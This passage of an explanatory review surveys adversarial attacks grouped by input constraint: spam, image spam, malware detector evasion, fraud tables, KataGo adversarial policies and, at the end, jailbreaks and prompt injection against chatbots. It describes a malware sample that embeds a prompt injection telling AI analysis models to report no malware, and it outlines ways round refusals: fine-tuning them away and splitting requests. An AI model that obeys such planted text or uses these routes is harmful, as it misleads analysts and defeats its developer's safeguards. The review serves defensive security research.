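Spammers can also keep an incriminating word but change its spelling. In *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching in Explicit Feature Space*, Sculley, Wachman and Brodley list the 25 most common forms of "Viagra" in a 2005 collection of spam, including "Vi@gra", "Viaggra" and "V1AAGRRA", and say there were hundreds more. Readers have little trouble recognizing these forms, but a word-based filter has to learn each one separately, and many are too rare to learn.

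The filter by Sculley and colleagues splits text into short overlapping strings of characters instead of words. With strings of three characters, "viagra" becomes *via*, *iag*, *agr* and *gra*. The misspelling "viaggra" still contains three of these four, so it gets much of the same weight. "Vi@gra" contains only *gra*. To catch more cases like this, the filter also records each string with its second character removed. Both *iag* and *i@g* then become *ig*, which gives the two spellings another string in common. Sculley and colleagues borrowed the idea from biology, where researchers use similar methods to compare genes that have mutated.

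Sculley and colleagues entered four versions of their filter in a 2006 spam filtering competition. Each filter compared pairs of one spam and one legitimate message, and its score was the percentage of pairs in which it ranked the legitimate message as more likely to be spam, so lower scores were better. On public English mail, the four versions scored between 0.04% and 0.06%, compared with 0.3% for the median entry. On Chinese mail they scored between 0.002% and 0.005%, against a median of 0.03%, but so many filters did well on this collection that Sculley and colleagues suspect the test was flawed. On one private collection they were slightly worse than the median, at 0.32% to 0.39% against 0.3%. The competition didn't score misspelled messages separately, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from handling them. In a later paper, *Relaxed Online SVMs*, strings of exactly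 four characters gave the best results most consistently.

Gilmer and colleagues hold up this work as an example of how to study adversarial examples for security. Sculley and colleagues saw what spammers were doing and built a defence against it. They didn't claim to stop every disguise, and a determined spammer could still find messages that the filter missed. But the defence forces spammers to distort words further, and at some point customers can't read them either. A defender can't rely on this limit when no person needs to read the attacker's input.

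Some disguises don't make the text any harder to read, such as replacing letters with different characters that look identical. Converting the text to a standard form before filtering undoes many of these disguises.

### Padding that reads like real text

In 2005, Lowd and Meek considered having filters treat lists of unrelated words as a sign of spam, but rejected the idea because a spammer could turn such a list into plausible text. The spammer could simply search the internet for paragraphs that contained the right words, or use the more sophisticated method of having a language model write the sentences. Current language models can do this for almost any list of words, at very little cost.

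They can also rewrite the advertisement as often as the spammer likes. This weakens the main assumption behind the $\ell_0$ limit, that the spammer has one sales text and is unwilling to change it. A spammer with many fluent versions has no reason to limit the number of changed words, or to accept misspellings that make the seller look dishonest.

No matter how spammers reword a message, the recipient still has to understand the offer and needs a link, a telephone number or some other way to respond. A filter can check where a link leads, however well the surrounding text reads. Spammers can change their links too, but each new website or telephone number costs more than rewriting a paragraph.

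### Spam in pictures

Spammers can hide their words from a text filter by putting them in an image. Gilmer and colleagues reprint one such image to show that it has no meaningful starting input. The spammer made the whole picture from scratch, so comparing it with a random photograph would not help a defender.

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, looked for a newer kind of image spam, sexual pictures that advertise apps, websites and other services. In 2018 they collected 4,042,698 images from the Chinese discussion site Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo, both of which prohibit explicit content. The advertiser has to get both a picture that attracts attention and usable contact details onto the platform.

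The search tool relies on these two requirements. It keeps only pictures that contain text or a QR code, then finds the people in them and checks each person separately for explicit content, because an advertiser may cover most of a picture with noise but has to leave something visible to attract customers. In a test on 500 images, half of them advertisements of this kind, the tool found 85% of the advertisements, and 91% of the images it flagged were advertisements. It usually missed an advertisement because it failed to detect the text.

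The search found 4,353 advertisements that got past at least one of four widely used detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai. Of these, 35.6% got past all four. Each detector caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of the images, but these rates understate the detectors' performance because Yuan and colleagues left out every image that all four caught.

| Change to the picture | Share of the 4,353 images |
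|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlay | 1.0% |

The changes were easy to see, and many images combined several of them, with 816 combining at least three. Yuan and colleagues also looked for images with almost invisible changes that had got past all four detectors, and found none. Their tool would have missed any image that fooled it too, so some attackers may have used such changes. Still, these findings are direct evidence from a large collection of real attacks on image classifiers, and they fit a content constraint much better than an indistinguishability constraint.

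Some advertisers disguised their contact details too, with slang, emojis or characters that sound alike. Others used oddly drawn QR codes that the WeChat app could read but three common scanners couldn't. These codes protect the contact details from automatic checks but shut out customers who don't use WeChat.

Suspending accounts seems to have been a weak deterrent. The advertisers posted from 3,080 Tieba accounts and 472 Weibo accounts, 1,676 of which were hijacked from legitimate users. One image appeared 4,171 times, from 251 accounts. An advertiser who posts from other people's accounts loses little when a platform closes one. A single campaign used 1,325 different images to promote at least seven apps, so it hardly mattered to the advertiser if a platform removed one of them.

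### The content troll

A person who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a social media site, whom Gilmer and colleagues call a content troll, has even more freedom than these advertisers. The troll's picture only has to be recognisably objectionable. It needs no contact details and nobody has to respond to it, because the troll isn't selling anything.

The original description of the troll is slightly confusing. In it, the troll wants to post any objectionable content, but its changes must also maintain "the specific semantic content" of the picture, which sounds like a content-preserving perturbation. Both can be true at different stages. While altering one picture, the troll has to keep it objectionable, and the obvious way to do that is to preserve what it shows. If the alteration fails, the troll can choose another picture.

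The tool built by Yuan and colleagues wouldn't help much against a troll, because it starts by discarding pictures without text or a QR code. But users are more likely to report a troll's pictures, since many of them will be offended, than an advertisement for sexual services, since some of the people who see it want the services. The harm a troll does therefore depends partly on how quickly the platform acts on those reports.

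## Malware that must still run

Malware, like spam, is a content-constrained input, but its payload has to work on the victim's computer, and nobody has to read it. A program with one damaged instruction may crash, while a spam recipient can usually make sense of a garbled advertisement.

### The program and the detector's view of it

A machine learning malware detector often works from a list of a program's features, such as whether the program can send text messages or which web addresses it contains. Researchers call the set of all possible programs the problem space and the set of all possible feature lists the feature space. If $z$ is a program and $\varphi$ is the procedure that extracts its features, the detector receives only $x = \varphi(z)$.

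An attacker can change each pixel of a digital photograph independently and still have a valid picture, but changing one feature of a program can stop it from doing what the attacker needs. Suppose an app makes money by secretly sending text messages to premium numbers. Changing its "sends text messages" feature from 1 to 0 might get it past the detector, but the app could then no longer send the messages that make it money.

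Adding a harmless feature can also be harder than it looks, because the new code may need other code to support it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* calls the resulting extra changes side-effect features. An attacker who wants to change the features by $\delta$ ends up with

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $z'$ is the altered program and $\eta$ is the side effect. Take a detector that adds up a weight for each feature and flags any app with a score above zero. The malicious app scores 1.0, and a harmless feature with a weight of −1.5 would bring it down to −0.5. If that feature also requires a permission with a weight of 0.7, the score is 0.2 and the detector still flags the app. (The weights are invented.)

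The number of changed features is also a poor guide to whether the payload still works. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that inserting many instructions that do nothing may change the features a lot but leave the payload intact. Removing a single script tag, however, may disable the payload.

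### Four conditions for a working attack

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* sets out four conditions that an altered object must meet. The last column shows how the paper's attack on Android malware detectors meets them.

| Condition | Question | Android attack |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | What can the attacker change automatically? | Adds code and removes none |
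| Preserved semantics | Does the payload still work? | The added code never runs, so the app behaves as before |
| Plausibility | Would an analyst take the result for a real app? | The added code comes almost entirely from real apps |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Does the change survive any cleaning before classification? | Tools that strip out unused code have trouble telling that this code is unused |

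No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers either run tests or make only changes that cannot affect the payload. Plausibility matters only if somebody inspects the program. In the extended version of the paper, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) list "absent artifacts" in place of robustness to preprocessing.

The paper also proves two results that connect the spaces. First, a program that evades the detector can exist only if some permitted list of features evades it. A defender who could show that no permitted list does so would therefore be safe from every program without examining any, provided the permitted lists include everything attackers can produce. Second, if an evasive list exists and the attacker can build a program to match any permitted list, the attack will succeed. Attackers can match any permitted list with digital images,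 but generally not with software.

### Defences that counted changed features

Early defences for neural network detectors assumed that attackers would change only a few features. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) used 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious, described by 545,333 yes-or-no features. The attacker could add at most 20 features, all in the manifest, a file in which an app declares its components and the permissions it requests. Grosse and colleagues chose this limit so that an altered app would still have a fairly typical number of features, since the average app has 48.

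Within that limit, most of their networks missed about 60% to 80% of the malware they had previously caught. None of the defences helped much:

- Giving the detector fewer features generally made things worse. When it used only the manifest, the attack succeeded up to 99% of the time.
- Distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that the first one outputs, cut the attack's success rate to 38.5% in the best case, but the network then missed more unaltered malware.
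- Further training on 100 altered apps lowered the rate from 73% to 67% for one network. Using 250 raised it to as much as 79%.

*Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection* (2016) let the attacker add at most 10 of the 10,000 features that described what Windows programs did on a computer. Its defence blanks out a random 80% of the features before classification, so the attacker can't know which additions will count. With this defence, the detector caught 62.3% of altered malware, up from 30.0%, and its ordinary accuracy fell by about one percentage point. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested the same idea and found that its results varied a lot.

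The limit of 10 added features probably makes this defence look stronger than it is. If the detector randomly ignores 80% of features, only two of the ten additions count on average. An attacker who adds 50 features gets ten through on average, and the detector also ignores most of the features that made the program suspicious. Adding code that never runs is unlikely to break the malware, although the paper justifies the limit by saying that large changes might.

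Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would start from a random malicious program in the detector's training data, or care how many of the defender's features they changed. Malware authors already write viruses that encrypt their payload and vary the code that decrypts it. In spam research, the $\ell_0$ limit at least reflected the spammer's wish to keep the sales text, but malware authors have no similar reason to keep a manifest short.

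Antivirus companies often flag programs simply for hiding their code, which is some reason to limit changes. But such flagging penalises changes that look suspicious, regardless of how many features they affect.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* tests an Android attack with no limit on the number of changed features. The study used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. The detectors were DREBIN, which gives each feature a weight, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads the weight over more features. Evading Sec-SVM took more than 50 changed features on average, so a test with a limit of 20 would have made it look very secure. The attack evaded both detectors every time, usually in less than 100 seconds per app. These figures exclude apps on which the researchers' editing software crashed, and the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

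Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, was also worse than DREBIN at catching unaltered malware. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, Sec-SVM missed 1,844 (about 31%) and DREBIN missed 622 (about 10%). A test set attack, which submits unaltered malware, would therefore be about three times as likely to succeed on each try against Sec-SVM.

### Features the attacker cannot change

Gilmer and colleagues concede that an imperfect detector may still be useful if its features are hard to alter. Companies often assume that a determined attacker could fool such detectors, and deploy them to catch known malware from unsophisticated attackers or to send suspicious files to the right expert.

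Tong and colleagues extend the idea by looking for "conserved features", which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the payload. One example is the entry in a malicious PDF that makes a script run when someone opens the file. They found 8 conserved features among the 6,087 that one detector used, 7 among the 961 used by a second, and 4 among the 135 used by a third.

Their simulated attacker starts from the features $x_M$ of a malicious file and looks for the features $x$ that minimise

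$$f(x) + \lambda \sum_i (x_i - x_{M,i})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i = x_{M,i} \text{ for every } i \text{ in } S.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the detector's score, which is higher for files that look more malicious, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each change, and $S$ is the set of conserved features. The sum is the usual squared $\ell_2$ distance, used as a penalty instead of a fixed limit. The condition on $S$ connects the simulation to real malware.

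They trained detectors against this attacker, against the same attacker without the condition on $S$, and against EvadeML, an attack that can insert, delete and swap parts of real PDF files. EvadeML runs each edited file on an isolated computer to check that the malicious behaviour remains. The table shows how many of 100 malicious files EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

| Detector | Original | Trained on plain feature changes | Trained with conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
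|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (file structure) | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost (file structure) | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate (file content, numerical features) | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
| PDFRate (file content, yes-or-no features) | 100 | 100 | 100 | Not needed |

Holding a few features fixed made a large difference for the two detectors that examine file structure. But for the numerical version of PDFRate, training against the unrealistic attacker was enough to stop EvadeML completely. A defence trained against an unrealistic attacker can therefore still work against real files, but only testing on real files can show whether it does. This training also made the detector catch noticeably less ordinary malware when it had to keep false alarms very rare.

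Detectors trained on EvadeML stopped nearly all of its attempts but protected poorly against other attacks. Most of these detectors caught nothing from MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, while those trained with conserved features held fixed caught everything.

A detector can't rely on conserved features alone. One that looked only for JavaScript would flag 4% of harmless PDFs and miss 14% of malicious ones. Tong and colleagues also wrote an attack that exploited a flaw in how PDFRate's software read certain names in a file, which made the conserved features seem to disappear. A detector that used only those features then caught none of the malware. Another detector, which used all 135 features and held the conserved ones fixed only during training, still caught 98%. Whether a feature is conserved therefore depends on the software that extracts it as well as on the malware.

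### Harmless additions

It is usually much easier to add to a program than to remove something from it. For example, extra bytes at the end of a Windows program don't affect its code. In 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber got known malware past Cylance's commercial antivirus product by appending text from a video game, and the malware worked as before.

A defender can respond with a monotonic classifier, in which an added feature can only make a program look more malicious, so harmless padding doesn't help the attacker. But *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* reports that for Windows malware such classifiers raised many false alarms and caught 13% less malware on average. It also leaves open whether an attacker could start with a harmless program and add as little malicious code as possible.

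Some newer additions target AI models that help analysts read code. In 2025 the security company Check Point described a malware sample containing a prompt injection, with instructions for any such model to report that it had found no malware. The models Check Point tried did not follow the instructions. The added text doesn't affect the payload, so it easily meets the constraint on function. It does badly on plausibility, because a human analyst who finds instructions to an AI model inside a program has good reason to look more closely.

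### Fraud records and other tables

Classifiers that detect fraud or assess loan applications usually work on tables, with one row for each transaction or person. The attacker again has to produce something real that matches the altered row. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing page described by the share of its links that are empty and the share that lead to other sites. An attack that changes each number separately might produce a row in which 100% of links are empty and 20% lead to other sites, which no page could match.

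CaFA is a system for testing classifiers, and it learns such rules automatically from the data. It uses denial constraints, which are lists of statements that can't all be true of a pair of rows. For example, two customers shouldn't have the same postcode but live in different states:

$$\neg\big(x_{\text{postcode}} = x'_{\text{postcode}} \;\wedge\; x_{\text{state}} \ne x'_{\text{state}}\big).$$

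If $M$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label, $T$ the set of rules and $B$ the attacker's budget, the attacker needs a change $\delta$ such that

$$M(x+\delta) \ne y, \qquad x+\delta \text{ satisfies } T, \qquad \text{Cost}(\delta) \le B.$$

Ben-Tov and colleagues used a better search to make attacks that obeyed rules of this kind succeed 87.6% of the time. Earlier attacks under the same type of rules had succeeded at most 60% of the time, at least partly because the attacks were weak, but researchers had concluded that the rules make classifiers more robust.

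A real attacker may also not have to obey a learned rule. The attacker must obey it if the database rejects any row that breaks it, but if the rule is only a pattern in past data, an unusual but genuine record can break it and still be accepted. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) mentions industrial systems that check known physical relationships between sensor readings separately from the classifier, so an attack that fools the classifier can still trigger an alarm. The paper also handles rules such as limits on the debt-to-income ratio, and reports success rates 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than the best earlier method.

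The budget $B$ is harder to set realistically. CaFA measures changes against this budget by how many features are altered and how far each one moves relative to its normal spread, so it can run on any table without expert help. Some earlier work instead asked experts to rate how hard each feature is to change. That takes more effort but may better reflect what a fraudster can do, since someone with a stolen card can choose a smaller purchase immediately but can't make a new account five years old.

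## Inputs with no constraint at all

If a stolen phone unlocks by recognising its owner's face, the thief can show it a mask, a printed pattern or anything else. The input only has to unlock the phone, whereas malware also has to run and a fraudulent payment also has to go through.

Gilmer and colleagues mention the iPhone X, which examines the depth and brightness of a face and uses neural networks in deciding whether to unlock. They cite a news report in which hackers said they had already fooled it. A phone's designer can still make a thief's task difficult by limiting the number of tries. Suppose each object the thief shows has a one in 10,000 chance of unlocking the phone, and the phone asks for a passcode after five failures. The thief then succeeds about once in 2,000 thefts. This estimate is far too low for a thief who can design an object in advance that is likely to work, for example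 from photographs of the owner.

### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) bred pictures that mean nothing to people but that a network labels with confidence. Their program altered pictures at random, kept the one that a network was most confident about for each label, and repeated the process on the kept pictures for many generations. Some runs changed each pixel separately, which produced static. Others changed a formula that draws regular patterns.

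| Network | Type of picture | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 10 labels | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits, 10 labels | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet photographs, 1,000 labels | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet photographs, 1,000 labels | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

People could not recognise the digits or objects that the networks identified, although some patterns shared a detail with the real digit or object. The "baseball", for instance, had red stitching on a white background.

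The way these networks calculate confidence helps explain the result. A network gives each label $k$ a score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the network cannot output "none of these". If one of ten labels scores 12 points above each of the others, its probability is 99.99%, whether or not the picture resembles the training data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a network may assign a much larger region of the input space to "lion" than pictures of lions occupy. A model that also estimated how likely a picture was to occur could lower its confidence on unlikely pictures, but such models did not yet work well on ImageNet photographs.

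They also tried retraining the network with an extra label for fooling pictures. On digits, this did not help even after 15 rounds, when fooling pictures made up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, one round cut the network's median confidence in newly bred patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also gave the new label to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same pattern-drawing method. It had learned to detect that method, so the retraining may not help against an attacker who uses a different one.

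These pictures would be hard to use against a phone. The program needed to see the network's confidence over many generations, but a phone shows only whether it has unlocked. The thief could evolve pictures on a different network and hope that they also work on the phone. Two ImageNet networks gave the same label to 17% to 21% of the pictures.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Attackers can also exploit a system over many moves. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group by occupying every point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays far better than any human. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

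In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. In a game, the rules of Go allowed it only to place stones or pass, like any player, but its moves did not have to be good or look sensible.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the patched program, which lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays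 above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Ring adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defence.

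The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness. People can exploit it too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

Wang and colleagues contrast their approach with work that made KataGo play badly by adding two moves to the board. They object that an attacker who could force an opponent's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign. Gilmer and colleagues raise a similar objection to subtle changes to stop signs.

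### Defences that stop only the old attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

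*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The first alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the vulnerability. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the institute that carried out the research.

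| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same version | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
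| Same defence | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same defence | Ring, from the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks take more computation, and extra search sometimes helps a lot, as in the drop from 81% to 4%. But the separate adversary used less than 5% as much computation as the program it attacked. Most of the new attacks were also variations on the ring, which a person can learn to recognise after a short explanation.

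Defending against any one adversary took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, if researchers can find attacks with less computation.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites adversarial policies as a way to exploit KataGo. The paper studies programs that prove whether a group of stones can survive. Such a proof includes an answer to every relevant move the opponent could make, so it holds even against a new adversary. However, these programs solve local problems and do not play whole games.

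### Deciding what counts as an error

Under the standard rules, an altered picture keeps the label of the picture it came from. Almost no possible picture is close enough to a labelled one to get a label this way. Brown and colleagues estimate that at most one in $10^{4494}$ possible pictures lies within 16 brightness steps of a picture in the ImageNet test set, though their formula gives a much smaller share, about one in $10^{47354}$. Most of the remaining pictures look like static, but they also include every photograph that nobody has taken yet.

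We can identify some systems' errors without comparing the input to a similar one. A phone that unlocks for anyone but its owner has made an error, whatever the input. In Go, the final score determines who won. But every Go program loses some games to better players, so Tseng and colleagues define robustness by whether an adversary can make the program commit game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much computation it takes to train a winning adversary, and whether the program can overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

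For pictures, researchers usually have to ask people what each one shows. Song and colleagues used a second classifier to try to keep their generated digits recognisable. But when they generated 1s to fool the stronger of their two certified models, people recognised only 57.3% of them as 1s. If Song and colleagues had trusted the intended labels, they would have counted the rest as successful attacks.

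Human judges are slow and cost money, so researchers have tried replacing them with AI models. Fazlija and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether pictures looked modified. It consistently flagged the altered pictures from four of their six attacks, while people noticed a difference with all six. GPT-4o may therefore be useful for an initial check, but a picture that passes still needs a human judge.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

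Brown and colleagues' contest was an attempt to test image classifiers without a norm bound. They chose birds and bicycles because people can easily tell them apart and ordinary models can reach perfect accuracy on unaltered photographs, but nobody could easily write a program for the task without machine learning. For each picture, a model answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". If $y(x)$ is the label that the human judges unanimously give picture $x$, the model must satisfy

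$$f(x) \in \{y(x),\ \text{abstain}\}$$

for every picture with such a label. To win the main prize, it must keep this up for 90 days, and it must also answer correctly on 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures.

Attackers receive the complete model, including its code, so they can test as many pictures as they like in private and submit only one that works. If they try a million ordinary photographs of birds and bicycles, the model has an even chance of making no confident errors only if its rate of such errors is below about one in 1.4 million. Attackers can also design pictures to fool the model, which makes an error more likely.

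Brown and Olsson (2018) announced the contest in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, inviting "absolutely any image of a bird or a bicycle", including photographs, 3D renderings and composites. The detailed rules are stricter. At least three judges must agree that the picture shows a real bird or bicycle, or a photorealistic rendering of one, and the object must be complete, unobstructed and at least half the size of the picture. The ban on drawings and toys brings these content-constrained attackers close to the non-suspicious class as well.

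Letting a system abstain works better in some applications than in others. A phone can ask for a passcode when its confidence is low, which delays its owner by a few seconds. A Go program has to choose a move, and a self-driving car has to do something even if it cannot identify the object ahead. Some attackers also want the system to refuse. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, the attacker publishes pictures that make a safety filter reject harmless requests. This attacker would gain nothing under the contest's rules but could do real damage to a service.

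Several later papers also use "unrestricted" for attackers who still face a constraint:

- *VENOM* (2025) uses the same definition as Song and colleagues, which requires a natural-looking picture.
- *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) requires the result to keep the meaning of an original picture.
- *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses the word for natural-looking changes to properties such as colour, rotation or style.
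- *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), which describes a separate contest for attack methods, allows large, visible changes if people can still recognise the picture.

None of these attackers could submit random static, so a defence against "unrestricted" attacks may not protect the owner of a stolen phone, because the thief can try to unlock it with any input.

### The warm-up and the missing contest

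Before opening the contest to attackers, Brown and colleagues ran a warm-up with three fixed attack methods. Two searched for small pixel changes, one within an $\ell_\infty$ limit and the other within an $\ell_2$ limit, and the third tried many rotations and shifts. A copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, preserves the results, which give the model's accuracy when it answers on 80% of the pictures.

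| Model | Ordinary pictures | Rotations and shifts | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, trained on the contest's pictures | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Undefended, trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Defended entry, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Defended entry by Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

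In April 2020, the organisers wrote that they were checking the last entry and preparing to launch the full contest, but there is no sign that they ever did. As of December 2025, Brown and colleagues' code repository had not changed since 17 September 2020.

The perfect score shows that the model withstood these three methods, and the $\ell_2$ test used only 100 pictures. Brown and colleagues had warned that a model could pass such tests without becoming robust. They built a deliberately trivial defence that adds a little random noise to each picture and reports every answer with full confidence. The noise disrupts the $\ell_2$ attack, which has to follow the exact boundary between two labels. Reporting full confidence stops the $\ell_\infty$ attack, which relies on small changes in confidence to track its progress. Both attacks fail, but the model still makes the same kinds of mistake.

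This trick does not work against the rotations and shifts, because that attack tries them all. Qin and Uesato's perfect score there is some evidence that their model was better than the trivial one, but no one attacked it under the contest's rules with new photographs, renderings or composites. Researchers did run the equivalent test in Go. The program from the nine-round defence beat the first eight adversaries it had trained against, then lost to a new adversary in most of its games at 512 visits.

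## Jailbreaks and prompt injections sorted by input constraint

A chatbot accepts any text its user types, so a user who attacks it has about as much freedom as a thief holding objects up to a stolen phone's camera. The user's attack is a jailbreak if it makes the model produce something its developer forbids. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads for somebody else, such as a web page or an email. This attacker has much less freedom, because they control only part of what the model reads, and a person may read that part too.

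*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes malicious users from malicious third parties partly by their need for stealth. A malicious user does not need it, while a malicious third party may face stricter limits. These limits depend on where the planted text appears and who else sees it.

### Jailbreaks

A person who jailbreaks a chatbot has no starting input and usually no human observer. They can write almost everything the model reads, but the developer adds standing instructions and the chat software inserts markers to separate the turns. Carlini and colleagues treat these markers and the earlier conversation as fixed. This restriction comes from the attacker's tools rather than from a need to satisfy an observer, as does the thief's need to build an object that the camera can see.

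*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) defines a jailbreak as a rewritten request that the model answers, although it has the same intent as a request the model should reject. Read literally, this definition makes a jailbreak a content-preserving perturbation of the original request. But an unrelated text that produced the same answer would serve the attacker just as well. Most jailbreaks therefore seem to belong among unconstrained inputs, though the attacker needs a particular kind of output, which may be hard to get.

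How hard a jailbreak is depends on what the user wants. Carlini and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained a chosen toxic word. That test would suit someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot and, like the content troll, will accept almost any forbidden output. Someone who wants dangerous instructions needs them to be correct, so a model that agrees to help and then writes nonsense is useless to them. Rando and colleagues point out that many tests count any reply other than a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. People without expertise also struggle to judge whether instructions would work. Published success rates may therefore overstate how often attackers get what they want.

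Most researchers now use another language model as the judge. If $r$ is the original request, $x$ the attacker's input and $M(x)$ the reply, the attack succeeds when

$$J(M(x), r) = 1.$$

Boreiko and colleagues note that a judge $J$ that detected every jailbreak would solve the problem, since a developer could run it on each reply and block the harmful ones. With an imperfect judge, a defence can look better than it is. For example, Rando and colleagues note that an output filter resembling the judge may score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful replies as the judge.

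Anyone who can download a model's weights can also train the model further until it stops refusing. Research on image classifiers ignored this attack as trivial, since an attacker who could retrain the classifier could just make it inaccurate. But a retrained language model can give the attacker harmful answers, which are useful to them even if the retraining damages the model's other abilities. Resistance to jailbreak prompts therefore protects a downloadable model only against people who can't or won't retrain it.

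When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor both requests and replies. A jailbreaker then risks losing their account with each flagged attempt, as does someone who uploads banned pictures. If the developer checks only for certain known attacks, the user can send anything else without penalty.

### Why pictures got a bound and forbidden answers did not

Research on jailbreaks has no standard limit like the $8/255$ used for small photographs. Rando and colleagues explain this by the way each field defines an error. The right label for a picture depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier has done nothing wrong. A tester who wants to count errors automatically has to know that the altered picture still shows a cat, and a small norm bound makes that a safe assumption:

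$$\text{error if } f(x+\delta) \ne y(x), \quad \text{assuming } y(x+\delta) = y(x) \text{ whenever } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

A forbidden answer, by contrast, is forbidden whatever the user typed. If $B$ is the set of forbidden answers, then

$$\text{error if } f(x) \in B.$$

The second condition doesn't include the correct label $y(x)$, so the tester has no reason to keep $x$ close to any other input. On this account, the norm bound was a way to keep labels valid, which would have been useful even if nobody had claimed that attackers needed to be stealthy.

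Some researchers conclude that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial pictures. An image classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole and never label a cat that way, while a chatbot just has to avoid the outputs in $B$. Rando and colleagues doubt that this makes the problem easier, because people can express the same harmful knowledge in many ways. A user can also split a harmful request into questions that look harmless, and the replies together can contain what the user wanted even if none of them is in $B$. A chatbot that refuses everything would avoid $B$, but it would be useless.

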